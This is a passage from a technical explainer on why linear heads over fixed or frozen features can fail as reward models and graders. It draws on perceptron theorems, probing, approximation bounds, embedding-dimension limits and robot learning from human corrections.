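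Minsky and Papert doubted that one intermediate layer would make computing connectedness practical. They conjectured that the number of units needed would approach the number of closed curves that fit in the image. They also gave a short step-by-step program that tests connectedness while keeping track of only two positions in the image. Connectedness is therefore hard for a machine that adds up separate pieces of evidence, but it isn't hard to compute in general.

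The book also gave Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about networks with many layers. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In the full passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Minsky and Papert also call it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment. According to Papert, people read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, though its proofs concerned only networks with one trained layer. Olazaran, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, attributes that reading to the rise of the rival symbolic approach to AI as an institution. Papert also admitted that some hostility lay behind the work. In a later interview, Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that a new training method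 had overcome the limits. He was right that the theorems still hold for the machines they describe, but he and Papert never proved that the extension was sterile, and later networks have shown that judgment to be wrong.

The theorems also do not cover a linear head on a frozen encoder that reads a whole text, because the encoder may already have computed the combination that the head needs.

### Present in the features, or readable by a linear head

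A property is present in a set of features if the features determine it, and linearly readable if a weighted sum of the features with a threshold can extract it. Features a and b together determine whether an answer's hedging matches the evidence, but this property is not linearly readable from them.

Researchers test for linear readability with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal values while the network stays unchanged. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to find security flaws in code, notes that researchers working on language models typically place a probe after each layer. A probe has the same form as a linear head on a frozen encoder, so its accuracy on new examples gives a good idea of how well such a head could predict the property.

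Like any feature map, a layer can lose information about its input but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain why information can still become easier to read from one layer to the next. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

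In their experiment on handwritten digits, a linear classifier working from the raw pixels had an error rate of 8%. When the pixels first passed through layers with random, untrained weights, the error fell to 2%. Those layers had learned nothing about digits and could not have added information, so the improvement came entirely from putting the same information in a form the classifier could use more easily.

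The results on ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, are harder to interpret. Probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. But each channel of a layer was pooled into a single value to keep the probes small, which left only three numbers per photograph at the input. The input probe failed partly because pooling had discarded most of the image, so the error rates reflect both missing information and information that was present but hard for the probe to read.

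If a probe succeeds on new examples, either the property or something correlated with it is linearly readable in data of that kind. If hedged answers in the data tend to be longer, for example, a probe for hedging may be measuring length. Testing it on short hedged answers and long unhedged ones would reveal this. Success doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that a reward model's head gives it any weight. Success on the training examples alone shows even less, because a probe with enough features can fit random labels, as Alain and Bengio warn.

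If a linear probe fails despite plentiful data, the property is not linearly readable. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But the property may still be present. For example, a linear probe for ab, trained on a and b, predicts 50% for every input, even though a and b completely determine ab. Alain and Bengio describe probing as a way to ask whether there is "any information" about a factor in part of a model, but only a positive result answers that question.

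When a linear probe fails to find a property, a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can help show whether the features contain it. If the flexible probe succeeds, the property is present, and the evaluator needs a better head or an added combination of features. If it also fails, the property may be missing, or the probe may need more data. Two inputs with identical features but different values of the property would show that the features don't determine it.

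### Vetoes and features that matter only together

A score is additive if each feature contributes to it separately, as in u₁(f₁) + u₂(f₂). The functions u₁ and u₂ can have any shape, but a given change in one feature always changes the total by the same amount, whatever the other features are. Converting the total into a probability doesn't affect the ranking.

An additive score can't represent a feature that is good only when another is present. Suppose raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one if both are accurate, and don't care about detail if both are inaccurate. To match these preferences, detail would have to raise the score of accurate answers but not inaccurate ones, and in an additive score it adds the same amount to both.

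How much this matters depends on how strongly one feature changes the effect of the other. Take two yes-or-no features whose four combinations are equally common, and write y₁₁ for the correct score when both are present, y₁₀ when only the first is, and so on. The lowest average squared error of any additive score is

(y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀)² / 16

In the hedging example the error is 1, and the additive score explains none of the variation. If an answer is worth 1 when it is both accurate and detailed and 0 otherwise, the error is only 0.0625, and the additive score explains two thirds of the variation. A high enough threshold on the score even identifies the answers with both qualities, but the score assigns the wrong relative values to the other answers.

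A veto is a feature that should make an answer fail however good the rest of it is. An additive score can only subtract a penalty, and no finite penalty is enough if the other features can raise the score without limit. Suppose a grader gives 0.01 points per word and deducts 10 for a fabricated source. A 1,400-word answer with a fabricated source scores 4, and a 300-word answer without one scores 3.

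A large enough penalty works as a veto if the rest of the score has a limit. Minsky and Papert used such a penalty in a diameter-limited machine that recognises triangles. Each corner adds 1 to the total, and anything that can't be part of a triangle, such as the loose end of a line, adds a very large amount. The machine accepts totals below 4. No feature can lower the total, so one loose end is enough to reject the figure. A rubric that adds up yes-or-no criteria also has a maximum score, so one criterion can act as a veto if it outweighs all the others combined.

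Several levels of veto require much larger weights. *reading perceptron book*, an online guide to *Perceptrons*, describes a machine that tests whether a pattern on a line is symmetric. It examines every interval between two black points, and the widest interval has to override all the narrower ones inside it. The weights must therefore grow roughly as (d!)², where d is the width of the interval. At a width of 10, (d!)² is about 13 trillion.

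Products of features avoid the need for huge weights. Let v = 1 if an answer contains a fabricated source and 0 otherwise. If the designer adds the product of v with each other feature to the list, a linear head can compute

(1 − v)(w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ)

which is 0 for every answer with a fabricated source, however high the other features are. If the weighted sum is positive for all other answers, the veto always holds.

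Products of a few features are not always enough. Suppose an answer passes only if its correct claims outnumber its errors and its citations also outnumber its errors. A weighted sum can check either condition alone, so each has order 1. A single weighted sum cannot check both, because a surplus of citations can make up for a shortage of correct claims. Minsky and Papert proved that the order needed to require two conditions of this form at once grows without bound as the counts grow. A head with one intermediate layer can apply the rule with three weighted sums, two to check the conditions separately and one to require both.

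## How many fixed features a task can require

Minsky and Papert restricted how much of the image each feature could read. But even when every feature reads the whole input, a fixed list can be too short for the range of scoring functions that a task might call for. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out how long the list has to be. He compared two ways of approximating a function of d numbers with a weighted sum of n terms. In one, the designer fixes the terms in advance and fitting changes only their weights, as with a linear head on fixed features. In the other, fitting also changes the terms, as in a neural network with one intermediate layer:

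f(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(aₙ·x + bₙ)

Each aᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the d inputs, and the function σ approaches 0 for very negative values and 1 for very large ones. Each term is one unit of the network, and fitting can adjust its aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ.

Barron compares adjustable units with fixed terms on functions that don't oscillate too much. He treats a function as a combination of waves and measures its oscillation by C, the sum of each wave's height times its frequency. For any function with a given C, n adjustable units can reduce the average squared error to (2rC)²/n on inputs within a distance r of the origin. No set of n fixed terms achieves an error of smaller order than (1/n)^(2/d) for all of these functions, where d is the input dimension.

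At d = 10, the error with fixed terms therefore falls no faster than n^(−1/5). Cutting the error tenfold takes about 10 times as many units if they adapt, and about 100,000 times as many if they are fixed. At d = 20, the multiple for fixed units rises to about ten billion. The advantage of adaptive units begins at three inputs, because at d = 2 both rates are 1/n.

### Why a fixed list runs out

Barron attributes the gap to the number of unrelated functions in the class. There are exponentially many waves with frequencies of the same size, and they are orthonormal, meaning that the product of any two different waves averages 0 and the square of each averages 1. A fixed list of features that omits some of these waves will approximate some functions badly.

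A short calculation shows why. Suppose the correct score could be any one of M orthonormal functions, and the designer must choose n features before finding out which. A linear head can capture some share of the variation in each function. Over all M functions these shares add up to at most n, because each feature adds at most 1 to the total. The average error is therefore at least

1 − n/M

and at least one function has an error that large.

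Parity functions are such a family. Suppose an answer has 20 yes-or-no properties, with all combinations equally common. Each subset of these properties has a parity function, which is 1 if the answer has an odd number of the properties in the subset and −1 if it has an even number. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of these functions, and they are orthonormal. On average, a list of 1,000 features captures less than 0.1% of the variation in one of them, even if every feature depends on all 20 properties. A designer who knew which subset mattered would need only one feature, the parity of that subset.

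Similar counting gives Barron's exponent. With d inputs, the number of different waves with frequencies up to m grows in proportion to m^d. The limit on C allows a wave of frequency m to have a height proportional to 1/m, so leaving it out adds a squared error proportional to 1/m². A list of n features can cover all the waves only up to a frequency of about n^(1/d), which leaves a squared error of about (1/n)^(2/d).

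Adjustable units avoid this problem because they have to fit only one function at a time. In his proof, Barron writes the function as an average over infinitely many units and then samples n of them at random. The error falls as 1/n, as it does for any average of random samples. But the distribution to sample from depends on the function, so a designer can't draw the units in advance.

The constant C can grow exponentially with d, and then even adjustable units may need an exponentially large n. Barron lists many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or √d. He also notes that no algorithm had been proven to find such accurate networks in a reasonable time. Fitting the units also takes data. In a bound he cites from related work, the total error with the best choice of n falls roughly as 1/√N for N training examples, so halving it takes somewhat more than four times as many examples.

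### Random features and a single neuron

Barron's lower bound concerns the hardest function in a broad class. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) shows that fixed features can fail to approximate even a single neuron. The paper studies random features, which a designer draws at random before training and then keeps fixed. They date back to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron and reappeared in theories of why very large networks train well, several of which treat the inner layers as if they stayed at their random starting values.

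In their warm-up example, the target is a weighted sum of d independent, normally distributed inputs, scaled to have a variance of 1. Each random feature is also a weighted sum of the inputs, in a random direction. With d/2 features or fewer, the squared error is almost certain to be at least 1/4 for large d, whatever the head's weights, because the features span at most half of the d dimensions and the target's direction probably lies well outside that span. A linear model trained on the raw inputs would learn this target easily.

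In the main theorem, the target is a neuron that outputs max(0, w·x + b). Suppose a weighted sum of r random features, with no weight larger than u in size, approximates the neuron with a squared error of at most 1/50. Then

r × u ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴)

where c is a positive constant whose value the paper doesn't give. Either the number of features or the largest weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the result holds without the condition on the weights, but they did not prove it.

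The proof combines about 6d² neurons into a zigzag function. If the zigzag points in a random direction, it has almost no correlation with any function chosen beforehand, so a moderate number of features with moderate weights can't reproduce it. If the features could approximate every neuron in the zigzag, they could also approximate the zigzag itself, so there must be at least one neuron they can't approximate.

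The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, features that are not exponentially large, and a steep neuron whose weight vector has length d³. One version covers features that start with a random linear transformation of the input. In that version, there is a value of b for which the result holds whatever the direction of w. A second version covers features of any kind, but shows only that they fail for some pair of w and b. Standard gradient methods can learn a single neuron when they can adjust its weights, though the existing proofs usually cover neurons without the constant b.

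### Learning which patterns matter

Because real inputs have more structure than random numbers, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) used a simple model of images in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Each image contains some of D possible patterns, such as lines and rectangles. The label depends only on how many of k relevant patterns are present, and each of the other patterns appears with probability p, which is at most 1/2. The evaluator should give a score of at least 1 to images with one label and at most −1 to images with the other, and its loss is the amount by which the score misses that threshold.

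Suppose a designer chooses N features with values between −1 and 1 without knowing which patterns are relevant, and then trains a linear head whose weight vector has length at most B. For any such list, if k is odd, greater than 3 and at most D/16, at least one task in the family forces an average loss of at least

p(1 − B√(2N) / 2ᵏ)

With 31 relevant patterns, a million features and B = 1,000, the bound is still more than 99.9% of p. It would fall to zero only if B√(2N) reached 2³¹, or about two billion.

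For each task, a short list of features and a small linear head bring the loss to zero. But the list differs from task to task, and the number of possible tasks is exponential. A two-layer network can adapt its features to its task. Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent can bring such a network's loss as low as desired without exponential size, provided there are enough relevant patterns and the background patterns are not too rare. Training first produces a rough version of the useful features, then improves them, and only then fits an accurate head.

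Adaptation succeeds here partly because each relevant pattern is correlated with the label even on its own, which gives gradient descent a signal to learn from. Shi and colleagues also prove that when every pattern appears independently half the time, any efficient method in a broad class fails to do even slightly better than guessing on at least one task. They say this class includes essentially all known training algorithms. So a trainable feature map helps only if the data contain clues about which features to learn.

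### Why pretraining changes the question

These lower bounds show that any list of features chosen without knowledge of the task does badly on some task in a large family. A frozen encoder's features are also fixed while its head is being trained, so it would do badly on some tasks of these kinds too. But the encoder may have learned the relevant patterns for a particular task in its earlier training, and the theorems don't determine whether that task is one of the hard ones.

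Shi and colleagues cite work in which networks learned features from unlabelled inputs and a linear head on those features was accurate. This is possible when the structure of the inputs shows which features are likely to be useful. The theorem about random transformations doesn't apply to a pretrained encoder, because training has changed its weights. Whether an encoder's features suit a particular reward has to be measured.

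The worst case becomes more relevant when a single encoder has to serve many tasks. A company might compute one embedding of each answer and use it to train a separate linear head, with its own weight vector, for each criterion it cares about, such as accuracy, tone or safety.

### One embedding for many criteria

Search engines have the same problem. In a common design, an encoder turns each document into a vector v and each query into a vector u, and the engine returns the documents with the highest values of u·v. The query vector corresponds to a criterion's weight vector.

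Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* how many dimensions embedding vectors need if every set of k documents among n is the correct result for some query. All vectors have length 1. The search has margin γ if each wanted document outscores every unwanted one by at least 2γ.

Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u and u′. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S. Query u must score i above j by at least 2γ, and query u′ must score j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

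(u − u′)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so u and u′ must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions limits the number of sets to (1 + 1/γ)^d. If K is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, then

d ≥ ln K / ln(1 + 1/γ)

When n is much larger than k, the margin γ also can't exceed about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. A gap of 2γ between the scores of the wanted documents and the rest means that their average vectors are at least 2γ apart. But the average of k randomly chosen documents typically lies no more than about 1/√k from the average of the others. Giving every document its own axis achieves the maximum margin. The query for a set is then the sum of its documents' vectors, scaled to length 1, so the wanted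 documents score 1/√k and the others score 0.

For sets of two documents, the best margin is 1/(2√2), about 0.354. A million documents form 499,999,500,000 pairs, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 26.94. Dividing 26.94 by ln(1 + 1/0.354), about 1.34, gives 20.1, so the vectors need at least 21 dimensions. Encoders commonly produce vectors with about 1,000 dimensions, and sometimes 4,096, which is well above this minimum.

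Larger sets require more dimensions. With a million documents and a margin γ of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of current models, the formula gives 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. But the margin cannot exceed 0.05 for sets of 100 or 0.0158 for sets of 1,000, however many dimensions are used. At these maximum margins, the formula gives 335 and 1,899 dimensions, respectively.

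Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, for the same problem, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√k, the largest order possible. To show sufficiency, one can start with the high-dimensional arrangement and project the document vectors onto far fewer random directions. The projection roughly preserves the lengths of the relevant combinations of document vectors, which guarantees that suitable new query vectors exist.

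The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion raises k log(n/k) by only about half. Bangachev and colleagues offer this to explain how embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions can work for enormous collections. But the theorem doesn't give a sharp constant, so a designer can't use it to determine whether 1,024 dimensions are enough for a particular collection.

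A real system also doesn't need a query for every possible set. If the sets it does need allow a larger margin, fewer dimensions are enough. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if m is the largest margin possible with any number of dimensions, a constant times log(n)/m² dimensions is enough to come close to m.

### Small dimensions and tiny gaps

If any positive gap is acceptable, the number of dimensions doesn't have to grow with the collection. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions that lets wanted documents score above zero and unwanted ones below it. If any set of k documents can be the wanted set, the sign rank is exactly 2k + 1 once the collection has at least 3k + 1 documents.

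The construction assigns each document i a distinct number tᵢ and the vector (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ²ᵏ). The entries of a query vector are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, and the query's score for document i is the polynomial's value at tᵢ. Such a polynomial can change sign 2k times, which is enough to make it positive at any k of these numbers and negative at the rest. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change the sign of any score.

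Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a million documents, or from a billion. But for a million documents, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ for this construction, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic could miss because it keeps only about 16 significant digits. Better arrangements may exist, but by Weller and colleagues' formula, none in five dimensions can have a margin above about 0.0046. The first version of their paper relied on sign rank, which the current version says gives a weaker requirement because it assumes no margin.

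A margin lets the system tolerate small errors. Bangachev and colleagues show that if the encoder's output changes by at most L for each unit change in the input, then with a margin of m, a query can change by any amount less than m/L without altering the results. A larger margin also allows coarser rounding of the vectors. A margin also helps with sets that the designer did not plan for. For example, an arrangement that retrieves every set of 100 documents with a margin of 0.05 can also retrieve every set of up to 110, although possibly with ties.

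Greater precision doesn't remove the limit set by sign rank. A frozen encoder with 2,048 dimensions can't support a linear head for every criterion that accepts 1,025 answers out of 4,000, even if each head has its own threshold. Most of these criteria, though, are arbitrary sets of answers that nobody would want to pick out. People care about far fewer criteria, and many of those follow patterns in the text that an encoder may already represent. But a grader also has to score new answers correctly, beyond the 4,000 it was built on, and these theorems don't address that.

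### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also tested real encoders on a task they called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents each describe a person and what they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

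The table shows recall, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the top results. The first six systems use one vector per document. GTE-ModernColBERT uses several, and BM25 is an older method that matches keywords.

| System | Dimensions | Top 100 of 50,000 documents | Top 2 of 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
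| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | one per word | 93.6 | 97.8 |

A shortage of dimensions can't explain why the single-vector encoders did badly on the small version. Weller and colleagues showed that twelve dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair among its 46 documents when they used free embeddings, which are vectors that an optimiser can set to any values instead of computing them from text. Promptriever had 4,096 dimensions and still missed nearly half of the correct documents.

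Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned an encoder on similar questions about other things people like, and its recall in the top 10 stayed at or below 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, recall reached 98.4% with only 32 dimensions. So 32 dimensions could hold nearly all the required distinctions, but training on similar questions did not teach the encoder to make those distinctions on the test questions. Shortening an encoder's vectors lowered its scores, which shows that these models used the extra dimensions but not that the task required them.

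BM25 did well because it effectively gives every word its own dimension, and a question about who likes apples shares a word with the correct documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms in the small version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly. A model that reads the criterion alongside the answer can look for the relevant features, whereas an encoder has to produce its vector before the criterion is known.

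### When the training loss is the obstacle

With free embeddings, the number of dimensions needed in practice also seemed to rise with the size of the collection. For all pairs among 100 documents, the optimiser needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula with γ = 0.1 requires only 4. Weller and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to results for up to 45 dimensions and extrapolated from it to predict that 1,024 dimensions can handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 about 250 million.

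Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss in place of InfoNCE. InfoNCE, a common loss for training search encoders, is lower when relevant documents have a larger share of the total exponentiated score. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With two correct documents per query, training with the sigmoid loss achieved a positive margin in about five dimensions, almost regardless of collection size, while InfoNCE again needed more dimensions as the collection grew. The cubic curve therefore shows what one loss achieved in these experiments, not a limit on embeddings.

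Bangachev and colleagues suggest a reason. In the form of InfoNCE they analyse, raising one correct document's softmax share lowers the other's, so the loss can't approach zero. It can even be very high when the ranking is perfect, if the two correct documents have different scores. The formula that Weller and colleagues print adds the two shares, which removes this trade-off, but the loss can approach zero when only one of the two scores far above the other documents. If a sigmoid loss summed over all pairings is below ln 2, every document is on the correct side of the threshold.

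The sigmoid result comes from free embeddings, and Bangachev and colleagues acknowledge that InfoNCE may have advantages on real data or for purposes other than retrieval. These experiments do not show that changing the loss would let a text encoder pass LIMIT. But when a linear head on a few thousand dimensions fails, having too few dimensions is only one possible cause. A designer can test for it by optimising free vectors with the same number of dimensions on the same labels, preferably with more than one loss. If the free vectors succeed, the embedding has enough dimensions for those labels, and the problem is what the encoder computes or how the head was trained.

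## How training misattributes a missing property, and how missing features are found

The raters who train the two-feature grader give higher ratings to answers that the cited pages support, but the grader has no feature for support. If longer answers tend to be better supported, training attributes part of the effect of support to length. The grader's scores then look accurate as long as length and support stay correlated.

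### Where the missing weight goes

Suppose the correct score is a weighted sum of several features, each measured from its average. Let J be the features that the evaluator receives and K the ones it lacks, so the correct score is w_J·x_J + w_K·x_K. Write Σ_JJ for the covariances among the included features and Σ_JK for those between included and missing features. Least squares looks for the weights v that make the average of (correct score − v·x_J)² as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

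Σ_JJ v = Σ_JJ w_J + Σ_JK w_K

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ_JJ gives the fitted weights:

w_fit = w_J + Σ_JJ⁻¹ Σ_JK w_K

Statisticians call the term added to w_J omitted-variable bias. The matrix Σ_JJ⁻¹ Σ_JK contains the weights that best predict the missing features from the included ones. The fitted head therefore adds the best prediction of each missing feature, multiplied by that feature's full weight.

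Let a be an answer's length and b its support, each with a variance of 1, and let the correct score be a + b. In the training data, a and b have a correlation of 0.8. A grader that sees only a gets a weight of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the correlation is ρ when people use the grader, its average squared error is

E[(a + b − 1.8a)²] = E[(b − 0.8a)²] = 1.64 − 1.6ρ

| Correlation in use | Error with the fitted weight | Error if every answer gets the average score |
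|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 3.60 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 2.92 | 0.40 |

On data like the training data, the grader accounts for 90% of the variation. If the correlation reverses, the grader does seven times worse than one that gives every answer the same score.

The least-squares weight of 1.8 is better for predicting scores on similar answers than a weight of 1, which is length's true contribution but would have an error of 1 on the training data. However, making an answer longer without improving its support then adds 1.8 to the score for every 1 it adds in value, which matters once developers train another system to raise the score.

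The borrowed weight can also give a feature's weight the wrong sign. If raters slightly dislike length and its correct weight is −0.5, adding the borrowed 0.8 makes the fitted weight −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the grader rewards padding.

With several included features, it can be hard to tell which weights to distrust. Suppose the missing property has a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with one included feature. A second included feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first but none with the missing property. The formula then adds 0.94 to the first feature's weight and subtracts 0.56 from the second's. The second feature can't predict the missing property alone, but subtracting it removes some of the variation in the first that is unrelated to the missing property.

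If the missing property is uncorrelated with every included feature, Σ_JK is zero and the fitted weights are correct. The missing property then only adds error, as noise would. A designer can create this condition by collecting training answers in which length and support vary independently. The fitted weight on length then becomes 1, and the error is 1 however length and support are correlated when the model is used.

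A more flexible head has the same problem, because the average correct score in each cell includes the average contribution of whatever the features omit. With pairwise preferences and normally distributed a and b, a Bradley-Terry model given only a learns a weight of about 1.6 instead of 1.8. If a and b are uncorrelated, the weight is about 0.75 instead of 1, because the omitted differences in b make the raters' choices look more random.

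### A push that teaches the wrong lesson

Robots make misattribution easy to study, because an experimenter can choose which features the robot has. Take a robot arm that carries a cup along the path with the lowest cost θ·Φ(path), where Φ adds up each feature along the path and θ holds the weights. If a person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as an estimate of the path the person wanted. The standard method then updates the weights:

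θ_new = θ − α(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α sets the size of the update. If the push lowers the arm, for example, the penalty on height increases and the robot keeps its arm lower from then on.

This rule changes the weight of every listed feature that the push affected, whether or not the person cared about it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot's list includes height above the table but not distance from people. Because the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, the robot learns to carry things lower. A single push that changes both quantities is enough to cause this error, even if they are not correlated in the long run.

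### Estimating whether any listed feature explains the person

Methods that keep track of uncertainty don't solve this problem by themselves, because they only compare one weighting of the listed features with another. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add an estimate of whether any weighting fits, which they call situational confidence. It is simplest for full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along a whole path. The robot assumes that

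P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(path)) / (sum of the same expression over alternative paths)

The number β describes how reliably the person chooses low-cost paths. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost always picks the cheapest path. Earlier methods set β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ:

1. The designers list 19 candidate weightings θ of three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. They scale each θ to length 1, because doubling θ and halving β would leave every probability the same.
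2. They list nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and give every pair of θ and β the same starting probability.
3. They generate 1,500 alternative paths to approximate the sum in the formula.
4. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies the probability of each pair by P(path | θ, β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, the robot treats the demonstration as unexplained. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

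For a given θ, a β above zero fits a demonstration best only if the demonstrated path has a lower cost than the average alternative. A person who is avoiding something missing from the feature list may take a path whose cost is average or higher under every θ, so the lowest values of β fit best. At those values, all paths are almost equally likely under every θ, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's estimate of θ.

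A push needs a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot looks for the smallest push u* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount as the actual push u, and computes

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the model puts on the person's effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and height is the only listed feature. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways wastes little effort, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. The person probably wanted something other than a change in height.

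To find out which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct particular features and then computed β̂ as if the robot had various subsets of those features. Corrections of listed features produced significantly higher values (p = 0.0017). Corrections of unlisted features still changed the listed ones by a noticeable amount, so the standard rule would have learned from them. The new rule multiplies the update by p, the probability that the listed features explain the push:

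θ_new = θ − αp(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

At p = 1 this is the standard rule, and at p = 0 the robot ignores the push.

### Twelve people correct a robot

Bobu and colleagues compared the two rules in a user study that both the 2018 and 2020 papers report. In each task, twelve people who had never used the robot corrected one of two faults: the arm carried a cup too high above the table, or it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in two tasks, and the robot had the relevant feature in only one of them. Every participant tried both rules on all four tasks.

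When the robot lacked the feature, the confidence-based rule left the final path's features significantly closer to those of the correct path (p = 0.001). The robot's weights also changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the rules did not differ significantly on either measure.

Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the rule keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright. The study was small, and the researchers showed participants the correct path beforehand. It is good evidence that the rule limits damage when the feature list is short and the omission is clear, but weaker evidence about people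 whose preferences nobody has defined in advance.

### When a correlated feature hides the gap

Bobu and colleagues tested harder cases with demonstrations from another 12 people. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When people guided the cup around the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weighting. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every weighting, as intended.

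The researchers then repeated the body-avoiding task from a different starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. Other people took a direct route that ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in every explanation of such a path. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence stayed low, although it slightly favored the laptop explanation.

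Bobu and colleagues call these inferences reasonable, since the robot may do the original task well enough by avoiding the laptop. That depends on the laptop staying near the person. If someone moved it to the other end of the table, the robot would still avoid the laptop but could pass close to the person's body. The grader fails in the same way when length no longer correlates with support.

The example of length and support also shows why detection fails in such cases. As training shifts more weight from a missing property to a listed feature, it leaves less error that could be used to detect the omission. If the correlation in training is ρ, the fitted weight on length is 1 + ρ and the unexplained error is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.5, the weight is 1.5 and the error is 0.75. At ρ = 0.95, the weight is 1.95 and the error is less than 0.1, which is easy to mistake for noise in the labels.

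The method can also wrongly suggest that a feature is missing. The feature for distance from the table added up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and then ran just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration left the weighting unclear even though the robot had the right feature, while the 12 demonstrations together indicated the correct weighting. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a wrong feature list from a wrong model of how people choose.

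Detection becomes harder as the set of possible rewards grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a reward that fits any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues recommend more demonstrations and more varied ones. Variety matters because twelve paths that all avoided both the body and the laptop would have made the robot more certain of the wrong explanation.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

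Detecting that a feature is missing doesn't supply the feature, so in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot stop when its confidence is low and ask the person to teach the missing feature directly. The person does this with feature traces, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

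Each trace supplies many comparisons, because every state on it should have a higher feature value than every later state. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with feature values in place of scores. To put all the traces on a common scale, training also pairs their starting points with one another and their end points with one another, with a target probability of one half. Ten traces of 31 states each yield 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. The person doesn't have to put a number on the feature, but can do so for traces that start or end partway along its range.

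The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It returns to the push it couldn't explain, which the new feature can now account for, and updates the feature's weight.

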